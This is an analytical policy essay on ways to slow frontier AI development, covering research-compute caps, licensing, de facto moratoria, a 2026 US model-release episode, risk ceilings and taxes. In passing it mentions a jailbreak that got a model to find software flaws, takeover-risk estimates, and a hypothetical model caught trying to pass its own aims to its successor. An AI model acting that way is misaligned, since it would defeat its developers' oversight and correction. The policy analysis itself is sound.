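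In the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that the company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capability research. These projects would be chosen at random, with probability proportional to the compute they used. An outside auditor would check everything. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in a document, such as their financial statements, that exposes them to serious liability for misreporting. They expect chief executives would then investigate their own companies more carefully, for fear of signing something false.

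Their example shows a company before and after a cut in capability research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that also feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company doesn't switch anything off, and its service to customers and its research that doesn't advance capability both more than double. This is the main advantage over a moratorium on data centres, under which a company could protect its research by cutting service to customers.

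Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic method isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap gives companies a strong reason to cheat. They believe additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule allows. An auditor with an employee's access may be able to keep the error that low within one country. Rival states would want technical tools that reveal what a data centre is doing without exposing its secrets. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) reports that these tools aren't ready to deploy.

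### How much a cut slows progress

In the example, capability research falls to 30% of its former compute, but progress should fall by less. Researchers would drop the least promising experiments first, and people can still think, read and analyse old results. The company also keeps the models it has already trained. A simple way to express this is

slowdown = kᵃ

where k is the factor by which research compute falls and a, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly progress depends on it. If a were 1, progress would fall in proportion to compute. The takeoff model's sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut corresponds to a = 0.78, and its 80% range to values between 0.54 and 0.90. Assuming that the same relation holds for other cuts, a company that now devotes 64% of its compute to capability research would slow down as follows:

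| Share still allowed | Cut in research compute | Slowdown | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 3.4 times | 2.6 times | 1.9 to 3.0 |
| 15% | 4.3 times | 3.1 times | 2.2 to 3.7 |
| 10% | 6.4 times | 4.2 times | 2.7 to 5.3 |
| 5% | 12.8 times | 7.3 times | 4.0 to 10 |

With 19% of its compute, the company would still progress at almost two-fifths of its old pace. The last two rows show how much the effect of the August proposal depends on whether published safety research also advances capability. If it doesn't at all, companies have 5% of their compute left and the slowdown is about sevenfold. If it helps as much as the group assumed, the slowdown is only about fourfold.

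Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by a year. The table suggests why the delay is about a year. A threefold slowdown would delay something six months away by a year and something two years away by four years. The estimate therefore depends on the group's forecast that the explosion is close. In *Analyzing SB 27*, an assessment of a Californian bill, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put their median dates for an AI that can fully automate AI research between May and the end of 2027. If those dates are too early, the cap would gain much more than a year, but society would also need the extra time less urgently. Larsen and Dean think one year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

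Whitfill and colleagues give a reason to expect the effect to fade. In their model, the length of tasks AI can do grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth halves capability growth. A cap on research's share of compute cuts research compute once, but research compute can then grow as fast as the company's total. If the company in the example doubled its chips every year, research compute capped at 19% of the total would return to its original level after 21 months. To prevent this, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or directly limit the amount of research compute.

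### A fixed allowance for each company

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026) proposes a yearly limit on the number of computing operations each company can use for all its research, including failed runs, with a progressive tax on use just below the limit. Computing that a company pays for elsewhere would also count if the results benefit its research.

A separate cap on the size of single training runs would back up the yearly allowance. If final runs take about a tenth of research compute, a company could otherwise give up its experiments and put the whole allowance into one run ten times larger. The cap would also help against false labels, because a company that might pass off thousands of small experiments as service to customers would struggle to do the same with one enormous run. A regulator could roughly check a company's total research compute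 by subtracting what its customers used from what its chips can do.

A company with an approved safety case for managing faster growth in capability would get a larger allowance. Companies could then recoup their spending on safety through extra research, an incentive that a flat cap lacks. But regulators would have to judge the safety case, and a company would gain a great deal from persuading them to accept a weak one.

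### Telling safety work from capability work

A regulator who requires companies to spend on safety must be able to recognise safety work. This is hard because much research improves both safety and capability, and the company knows far more about it than the regulator. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes checking whether the company has published the work, rather than trying to classify it. A company that labelled capability research as safety work would then pay the whole cost but share the benefits with every competitor.

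Researchers who have to publish everything may avoid experimenting on the company's most advanced code, which would make their results less relevant to the systems that matter. The group would allow some redactions and start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it to improve capabilities. It would raise the figure to 25% only if the work proved to be mostly about safety.

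The disclosure proposal reduces the problem by counting mixed work as capability research, so a company has little to gain from labelling it as safety research. But valuable safety research that also makes models more useful then has to compete with other capability research for room under the cap. A company limited to 15% might well drop it in favour of pure capability research.

The economist Li Gan questions whether extra compute for safety research has to come from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking the extra compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays them. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models.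 In the model, if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking compute from customers and concentrating the safety work early lowers the risk to 51%. A 25% risk falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research.

That is a serious argument for devoting a large share of compute to safety without capping capability research, but it depends on whether compute spent on safety reliably produces safety knowledge. It also applies to a company whose regulator limits both how much service customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed. Anyone who wants years of delay for negotiations or new laws has already rejected the limit on delay. Gan also finds that little is lost by committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability,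 the problem publication is meant to solve.

### Ways around the limits

Companies could prepare for a full stop by generating training data in advance. Once the stop ended, they would train on the stockpile and recover part of the delay within months. The stockpile would also be useful under a minimum share or a cap, because they could then spend what little research compute they had on training. Starting the limit suddenly gives them less time to prepare. If logging begins before the limit, regulators can at least see how much data each company has generated and account for it when they set the share.

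A company with a fixed allowance could split in two to get a second allowance, so regulators would have to treat related firms as a single company. A cap on the share of compute used for research would instead encourage acquisitions. Under a 15% cap, a company could do more research by buying a business with many chips and many ordinary customers, because 15% of the combined total would be more compute.

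Some of these problems already appear in SB 27, the bill that Lifland and colleagues assessed. Senator Josh Becker introduced it in the California legislature on 8 December 2026. From April 2027 it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland and colleagues support it, and have advised one of its sponsors, but consider a year's delay an optimistic estimate.

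Their main objection is that both limits cover only models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Methods have improved so much that a new model below that threshold can probably outperform a larger one that is several months old, so a company could automate its research with small, new models without waiting. Start-ups could also do research with the newest frontier models, and the results might reach the large developers. Developers would choose how to count their operations, and the bill doesn't require independent verification of the figures until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins. A legislature could fix most of these defects by removing the exemption for small models, counting outsourced research and starting the audits on the same day as the cap.

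### Leaders and followers

A cap on research compute can help followers catch up if it limits every company to the same amount, but not if it limits them to the same share of their compute. Suppose the leading company has 1,000 units of compute, a follower has 200, and both use 60% for research. The leader then uses 600 units for research and the follower 120, a ratio of five to one. A 15% cap reduces these to 150 and 30, which keeps the ratio the same. An allowance of 150 units each cuts the leader's research compute by three-quarters and leaves the follower's unchanged at 120, so they end up almost level. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* acknowledges that helping followers catch up is a drawback of its own design.

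Followers also learn of the leader's discoveries through published work, rumours and the outputs of its models. This helps them approach the frontier under either kind of cap, but it also means that they slow down when the leader does, even in countries that a national cap doesn't cover. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that this matters more than a lead of a few months in research. A cap on research leaves those chips in place, so the government could lift the cap if a rival came too close.

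### When the extra time comes

The most important weakness of a constant cap is that it adds most of its time too early. Suppose that AI research at full speed would go through three stages, lasting 12, 4 and 2 months as automation takes over. A threefold slowdown would stretch them to 36, 12 and 6 months. Of the 36 months added, 24 would come in the first stage and only 4 in the last, where the critical window is likely to be. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem, which is one reason it would ultimately prefer a ceiling on estimated risk.

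A cap could tighten as models improve. If it slowed the last stage tenfold instead of threefold, that stage would last twenty months. Tightening the cap in time would require reliable measurements of capability and a regulator that can act within weeks, because the stage would last only six months under the looser cap.

An age limit needs less judgement because it restricts research more as progress speeds up. But it does little at first, when new models are only slightly better at research than old ones. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as equal to or slightly better than age limits, but would ideally combine them so that the cap slows research immediately and the age limit restrains it later. They consider the choice close enough that if one turns out to be much easier to enact, supporters should push for it.

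## Licences, safety requirements and stops that no law declared

A licensing requirement forbids an activity until an authority approves it, whereas caps on training runs, chips and research compute limit amounts. The effect of licensing depends on what the authority requires and how fast it decides. Licensing becomes a pause if companies must prove something that nobody can yet prove, or if the authority never decides.

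Suppose a law requires a company to show, before it trains a larger model, that the model will not try to escape the company's control. The law delays each model by about six months if researchers can show this with six months of work, but if nobody knows how to show it, the law stops all larger models until somebody finds out. Legislators may vote for the law without knowing which effect it will have.

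The effect of a licensing rule also depends on what happens when the regulator doesn't respond to an application. If applications succeed unless they are rejected within 30 days, a regulator with too few staff will let through the ones it can't review in time. If nothing may start until the regulator signs, the same staff shortage will block those projects until they are reviewed.

### Licences to train, to use and to release

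A law could require separate licences for training a model, for using it inside the company and for releasing it.

| Licence | Forbidden without it | Still allowed | What the regulator can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train | Starting a run above a stated size or expected capability | Smaller runs, research with existing models | Forecasts, and tests of earlier models |
| To use internally | Putting the finished model to work on research | Training and testing | The model itself |
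| To release | Giving customers access | Training, internal use, building a successor | The model, and the company's experience with it |

Only a training licence keeps the model from being built, which is what a pause requires. But the regulator also has to decide when it has the least evidence, because the safety case must describe a model that doesn't exist yet. A regulator could reduce this problem by licensing a run in stages and testing the partly trained model before licensing the next stage.

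A licence for internal use can be based on better evidence, but the company has to run the model to test it, and an auditor must then distinguish testing from useful research. The AI Futures Project's nine-month age limit is a rule of this type that requires a waiting period instead of a safety case.

Requiring a licence to release a model does not stop a company from developing more capable ones. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and the regulator refuses to let customers use it all year. The company's researchers can still use it, and by the next January they may have trained a more capable successor with its help, advancing the frontier without releasing either model. A long refusal costs the company revenue and could eventually leave it unable to pay for the next training run, but a review of a few weeks has hardly any such effect.

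### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the 1990s companies needed approval under EU law to sell genetically modified crops in the European Union, and at the end of the decade the approvals stopped. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, attribute this to a political decision by the member governments to withhold further approvals until they had agreed on stricter regulation. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The European side categorically denied that a moratorium existed.

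A WTO panel disagreed in its reports of 29 September 2006. It found a general de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel, according to the US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. According to InforMEA, a portal on environmental law, the moratorium was general because it applied to every pending application, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. Five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals by acting or failing to act.

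The panel treated the moratorium as a decision to delay decisions and ruled that it had caused undue delay for 24 of the 27 products at issue. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe. Some governments had also banned crops that the EU had already approved, and in those cases the panel saw no sign that the evidence was insufficient to assess the risk. The companies were therefore held up mainly because the authorities wouldn't decide.

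The case shows that a minority can maintain a stop when approval needs a positive decision. An outside court may also be slow to end one. The ruling came more than three years after the complaint, when the EU had already begun deciding applications again. *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, reports decisions on ten applications since 2003, with more than 30 others under review.

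The halt kept new products out of one large market, but it did not stop companies from developing them or farmers elsewhere from growing them. American industry groups estimated the lost exports at about $300 million a year. The equivalent for AI would be a region that approves no new models while laboratories elsewhere keep training them.

### Heritable embryo editing in the United States

Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological treatment on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reported in June 2015 that a House spending bill would forbid the FDA to spend money on evaluating treatments that make heritable changes to human embryos. Congress passed a version of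 this restriction that December.

In *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*, the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group that supports the rule, credits the language to Representative Robert Aderholt. A 1996 law already barred federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos, but the FDA could still have considered an application from a privately funded clinic.

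Cutting off the money for reviews would not have been enough, because an agency that couldn't review an application also couldn't object within 30 days to stop it from taking effect. Congress therefore provided that such an application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never begin. The wording comes from a version in a 2025 spending bill, quoted by ERLC (2024), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention.

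The rule is called a rider because it is attached to a spending bill, and it is legally temporary. Congress has included it in spending packages since December 2015 (Advisory Board, 2019) and must renew it each year. Biopolitical Times' *What Rider?* reports that a House subcommittee dropped it in 2019 and that the full committee restored it two weeks later by bipartisan agreement. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* lists it as section 734 of the spending bill for fiscal 2027. Because the FDA may not look at the evidence, the rider has no condition that evidence could satisfy, unlike temporary moratoria that end when researchers have agreed on guidelines.

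MIT Technology Review's *Congress is going to renew its ban on creating CRISPR babies* reports that, besides gene-edited babies, the ban blocks a technique that combines genetic material from three people to prevent mitochondrial disease, and is one reason efforts to use that technique happened first in countries such as China and Ukraine. Laboratory research on embryos could continue in the United States if it used no federal money, and in 2017 scientists in Oregon reported editing embryos without starting a pregnancy.

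A similar rider forbidding an agency to consider applications could halt frontier training only if companies already needed federal permission to train, which they currently don't.

### New nuclear plants

The gap in approvals for new American nuclear plants is a less clear-cut example of a stop. Federal regulators approved no construction of a new power reactor between 1978 and February 2012, when they licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Utilities had ordered about 250 reactors in all since the 1950s and cancelled roughly half. Existing reactors kept running throughout the gap, and some that were under construction in 1978 opened during it.

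People who blame regulation point to nuclear safety rules that multiplied in the 1970s and again after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Builders had to redesign and rebuild parts of half-finished plants, and every year of delay added interest costs.

The rival explanation is slower growth in demand and higher borrowing costs. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis but grew much more slowly afterwards, so utilities had ordered plants they no longer needed. Interest rates rose above 10%. Many cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident. Later, cheap natural gas made new reactors a poor investment. Regulators licensed 14 reactors between 2012 and 2018, but utilities finished only the two at Vogtle.

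Those unused licences are strong evidence that something other than licence refusals stopped construction after 2012. They are weaker evidence about regulation as a whole, since a licensed plant must still meet costly rules, and they provide little evidence about the 1970s.

The two explanations also interact, so it may be impossible to divide the blame between them. Suppose a plant costs $2.5 billion under light rules and $3.5 billion under strict ones, and that it will earn $4 billion if demand is strong and $3 billion if it is weak. A utility would give up on the plant only if the rules were strict and demand was weak, and changing either condition would be enough to get it built.

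Requiring a costly safety case could stop AI development in the same way, even if regulators refused nobody. The effect would depend on how much investors expected the next model to earn, so the same requirement might end training in a bad year for AI companies but barely slow it in a good one.

### American model releases in 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks or defend against them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also ruled out using these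 provisions to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the administration had briefly considered licensing but still had little interest in regulation. The law and policy site Just Security argued that officials couldn't have required a licence without authority from Congress.

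Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different law. It imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it cut off all of them, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains.

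The cause was a report in which Amazon researchers described a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. It also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible, so applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but if it was right, the government had come close to demanding proof that no company could provide.

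The government eventually accepted something less. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

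On 26 June, OpenAI also postponed general access to a model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and gave it only to vetted partners. The administration had reportedly cleared general access by 8 July. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in an August article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that no single government step created a licence but that together the steps amount to one, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic.

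The administration had still not published its framework that October, when Conner returned to the subject in Lawfare, a legal publication. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. An advocacy group had already sued to obtain the text, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

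"De facto licensing" is a fair description of how these two companies released their models that summer. It was not a pause in development:

| | Stopped or delayed | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers' use of two models, for 19 days; foreign employees' use of them | Access to its other models; no announced halt to training |
| OpenAI | General release of GPT-5.6, for about 12 days | Use by vetted partners; no announced halt to training |
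| Others | Nothing, unless the threat of similar treatment delayed them | Open models, which the framework leaves out |

The ban on foreign employees may have slowed some of Anthropic's research, since it affected work inside the company. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports the exemption for open models and notes that it leaves the government without an answer to advanced Chinese models. The episode is good evidence that a government can withdraw a released model within hours, but it doesn't show that the same government could find and stop a training run.

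### A ceiling on risk

A regulator could approve a company's operations as a whole instead of each model. Under the AI Futures Project's version, independent assessors estimate the risk, and the company must keep it below a ceiling. To do so, the company might have to withdraw a model it had caught trying to pass its own aims on to its successor.

In the AI Futures Project's example, three companies go from an AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. The group thinks the regime could cut the risk to around 40%, an average of roughly 1% per company per month, without letting China take the lead.

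Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% risk, given that no takeover has happened before it, the total is

1 − 0.99^54 = 0.42, or 42%

Adding the risks would give 54%, which is too high because it counts some takeovers more than once. The group's footnote to the 1% figure discusses how to define the moment of takeover and doesn't contain this calculation. The figures are still consistent, since a total of exactly 40% needs 0.94% per company-month.

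This result assumes that the companies' risks are independent. If all three relied on the same flawed method, so that in any month either all failed or none did, the total would be only 17%. With five independent companies, it would be 60%.

A more serious problem is that 18 months is the time at full speed, and the ceiling is supposed to slow the companies down. If they take longer while staying just below 1% a month, the total rises:

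| Length of the period | Company-months | Total risk at 1% each | Ceiling that keeps the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 54 | 42% | 0.94% |
| 36 months | 108 | 66% | 0.47% |
| 54 months | 162 | 80% | 0.31% |

Companies that stayed at the monthly risk limit for four and a half years would create more total risk than the unrestrained race. They might stay well below the limit, since slower progress should make each month safer, but a fixed monthly limit doesn't require that. A fixed total for the whole period would require lower monthly risk as the period grew longer. The group expects the limit to change with what China does, and to be higher in some months if the early stages are less dangerous.

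Even 1% is a very permissive limit. The group compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that hourly rate.

Companies may be unable to show that they meet a ceiling on risk. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk of a takeover is below 1% per company-month would take 298 company-months without one. Three companies would need more than eight years, and their models would have changed completely in that time. Assessors would therefore have to rely on safety cases built from tests, monitoring and emergency plans. If they found none of these cases convincing, every company would have to stop the risky work, and the ceiling would produce a pause.

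### Assessors and the companies they assess

Whether that pause came at the right time would depend on the assessors. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. It would be modelled on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, and participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. A certificate may no longer describe a system that changes the day after it is issued. Most of the people who could do better tests work for AI companies.

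Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's procedures and monitor them continuously, rather than certify one version of a model. That is more realistic, but a company can follow good procedures and still build something dangerous, so a licence for procedures is less likely to stop development when the science is missing.

Another difficulty is who pays the assessors. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded assessors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their income from the firms whose securities they rated. They propose letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. They would also tie the funding to several years of guaranteed access, including to unreleased models, so that a company couldn't withdraw its money or access after a bad result.

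Assessors would also have to withstand political pressure, and the history of the June order gives little reason for confidence that they could. In May the White House had invited the heads of five companies to the signing of an earlier version, which was also voluntary. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop the signing. According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, got the testing period shortened to 30 days and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it to be mandatory. An assessor who could halt a company's most valuable project would face much more pressure.

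### Political misuse

The same discretion lets a government punish a company it dislikes. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June export controls because they were not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether the government was acting out of concern for safety or hostility to the company. The Center for American Progress describes how the power could be abused, for instance by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or by holding back a rival of a company in which the president's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but nobody outside the government could rule them out while the rules are secret.

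Most of these critics don't object to the power itself. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law, and the think tank would allow temporary restrictions if the government had to disclose them and courts could review them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would add free-speech protections to any licence for a model's parameters, even though it is unclear whether parameters count as speech.

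Such safeguards would make licences slower to issue and easier to challenge, and a published threshold helps companies design models that fall just below it. A classified test avoids that problem but makes unfair decisions harder to detect. The AI Futures Project accepts that limits on compute carry less risk of unfair decisions. They apply equally to every frontier company, and an official who ignores a breach is easier to catch than one who makes a biased judgement about risk.

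### Rules adopted for other worries

A legislature could also slow AI without mentioning catastrophic risk. For example, a strict privacy or copyright law might require permission for every text in a training set, and a company that couldn't get enough permissions would have to train on less data.

But a delay that depends on another concern ends when companies resolve that concern. The government withdrew Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity problem, and Anthropic got it back by adding a better filter, which did not change the underlying model's ability to automate AI research. Likewise, a company that lacked permission to use people's writing could turn to AI-generated text or do more reinforcement learning.

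These rules may also target the wrong things. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that a political backlash could lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. The embryo rider shows how long a rule can stay in force with side effects few people intended. Someone who wants a pause might still vote for a privacy law because it slows training, but should count only the delay that remains once companies find the cheapest way to comply.

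## Taxes, liability and compulsory insurance

A government can also make AI development expensive without banning it. A tax raises the cost in advance. Liability makes a company pay afterwards for harm its AI has caused, and compulsory insurance turns those possible damages into a premium the company pays before it starts. A higher cost stops a developer only if it exceeds what the developer expects to gain.

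Suppose a training run costs $5 billion. Company A expects it to bring in $20 billion, and Company B expects $6 billion. A 20% charge on the cost adds $1 billion, which eliminates B's expected profit, so B has no reason to go ahead. A's expected profit falls from $15 billion to $14 billion, and A continues. Stopping A would take a charge of 300%, or 700% if better methods or B's departure raised A's expected revenue to $40 billion.

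If a tax prices out one company but not another, the one that continues may well be the more dangerous. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours taxes partly because they let the most valuable uses of AI continue and price out the rest, but a footnote makes an exception for cases where the highest bidders also bring the highest risk. A company whose AI has begun to speed up its own research would value the next training run more than anybody else. A company might also expect a larger profit because it plans to skip tests that a competitor would pay for, or simply because it has more customers, and it would owe the same tax whatever its reason for valuing the run.

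### Prices and quantities

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the classic analysis of whether a regulator should set a price or a quantity. A regulator who knew everything could get the same result with a tax or a cap, because for every cap there is a tax that leads companies to the same amount. The results differ when the regulator doesn't know how much it will cost companies to hold back. A cap then fixes how much they hold back at an uncertain cost, while a tax fixes the cost of the last unit they hold back but leaves the total amount uncertain.

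Let q be the amount of restraint, for instance the cut in research compute. B(q) is the benefit to society and C(q) the cost to the companies. Weitzman's result for the advantage of a tax over a cap is approximately

Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″) = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of restraint. C″ is how fast that marginal cost rises as restraint increases. B″ is how fast the marginal benefit changes, and is negative because each further unit of restraint does less good than the one before. The tax is better when Δ is positive, meaning that the marginal cost changes faster than the marginal benefit, and the cap is better when Δ is negative.

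Suppose companies can cut their research compute in steps of a tenth. Each step costs $2 billion more than the last, and the regulator's estimate of the cost per step is typically off by $2 billion. If each step costs $2 billion more than the regulator expected, companies that face a tax will cut one step less than planned. That matters little when harm grows smoothly. If the marginal benefit of restraint falls by only $0.5 billion a step, the tax's advantage over the cap, Δ, is 4 × (−0.5 + 2) / 8, or $0.75 billion. If it falls by $10 billion a step, missing the target by one step is costly, and the cap is better by $4 billion.

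A danger that appears suddenly at some level of capability is an extreme version of the second case. The formula assumes smooth curves near the target, so it can't describe a sudden jump exactly, but the cap's advantage grows without limit as the benefit curve bends more sharply. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights might attract too few, which would be a disaster, or far too many. Similarly, a tax set slightly too low might do nothing to prevent an AI from escaping its developer's control, even though the same error would only slightly increase unemployment.

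This argument for caps is weaker when nobody knows at what capability level the danger begins. If it is equally likely to begin at any point between 160 and 200 on some capability index, each extra point in that range adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Expected harm then rises in a straight line, which favours a tax. But the tax has to match the expected harm, so if the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the correct charge is $2.5 trillion per point. No company could pay that, so for the largest risks a properly set tax would work as a ban.

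Two further results in Weitzman's article count against relying on taxes at the frontier. A tax has a stronger advantage when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, because those who can cut back most cheaply then make most of the cuts. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their costs tend to move together because they use similar chips and methods.

The other result is that a tax works badly where restraint is most expensive just when it is most valuable, since companies respond to high costs by holding back less. To allow for this, Weitzman subtracts the covariance of marginal cost and marginal benefit, divided by C″, from the tax's advantage. In the smooth-harm example, a covariance of 2 would turn the tax's $0.75 billion advantage into a $0.25 billion disadvantage. Company A may be such a case, because the closer it is to automating its own research, the more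 it would lose by stopping and the more others would gain.

### Taxes on output, capability and research

The main proposals differ in what they tax, and therefore in which risk they suit:

| Charge | Risk it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tax on AI output | Lost tax revenue, and job losses that grow with total use | Businesses can run open models themselves |
| Tax that rises with capability | Job losses caused mainly by the most capable models | Open models again, and capability is hard to measure |
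| Progressive tax on research compute | Progress too fast for society to adapt | Companies will pay more as research becomes more productive |

In the conference paper *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for a flat charge on tokens. At a rate of 10%, a company that sold a dollar's worth of tokens would owe ten cents to the government of the country where the customer is. The cloud provider that runs the model would check the token count. Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so each family of models would need its own rate.

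Irwin and colleagues want to replace the revenue that governments lose when AI takes over paid work, without discouraging AI development. They would tax only large AI companies' sales to final consumers, not sales to businesses that buy AI to build other services. A company's internal research would be exempt, though the tax could still slow that research a little by reducing the revenue that pays for it.

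They prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP because a developer can reduce its FLOP tax by making its model more efficient. If it halves the operations needed to produce a thousand tokens, the FLOP tax on those tokens also halves, although the tokens replace as much human work as before. They rate a FLOP tax as a high risk to innovation and a token tax as a low one. A supporter of slowing AI could accept both ratings and choose the FLOP tax, but would have to raise its rate as models became more efficient.

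Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, limit any tax on sales because a business that runs one on its own computers buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem and suggest research on registers of advanced chips. Until someone solves it, the tax can't exceed the extra cost of using an open model without driving customers away. If a task costs $10 with a commercial model and $13 with an equally good open model, including the trouble of running it, a tax above 30% gives the customer a reason to switch, in which case the government collects nothing and the worker still loses the job.

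*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* instead proposes a tax rate that rises with the model's capability. For example, models that score below 150 on an index could be exempt, with a tax of 20% at 160 and 60% at 170. This would spare weaker tools, on the assumption that they are more likely to help workers and that more capable models are more likely to replace them. The essay proposes checking that assumption against employment data. It favors a flat rate if job losses follow total use instead, and no tax if there are no unusual losses. Open models are an even greater obstacle to this kind of tax because the rate is highest for the most capable systems, and the 60% rate would become hard to collect once somebody published an open model that scored 170.

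A tax on research compute deals more directly with the speed of development. The essay combines it with a hard cap and would leave small users untaxed. Suppose a unit of compute costs $10 million. The first 100 units a year are untaxed, the next 100 carry a 50% tax and the 100 after that a 200% tax, so the price of another unit rises from $10 million to $15 million and then to $30 million. A company that gains $20 million from each extra unit stops at 200. If automation doubles that gain to $40 million, the company buys the next 100 too.

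This flexibility releases some of the overhang, since companies can use better methods without waiting for a rule to end. It also means the tax restrains them least when research is most productive. To keep progress steady, the government would have to raise the rates about as fast as the value of research grew. Customers can't escape this tax by downloading a model, because it falls on the work of making models, but developers in countries without the tax could still do that work and publish the results.

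Taxes have a practical advantage in the United States. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other laws often need a supermajority in the Senate. Tax authorities already have auditors and enforcement powers. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund.

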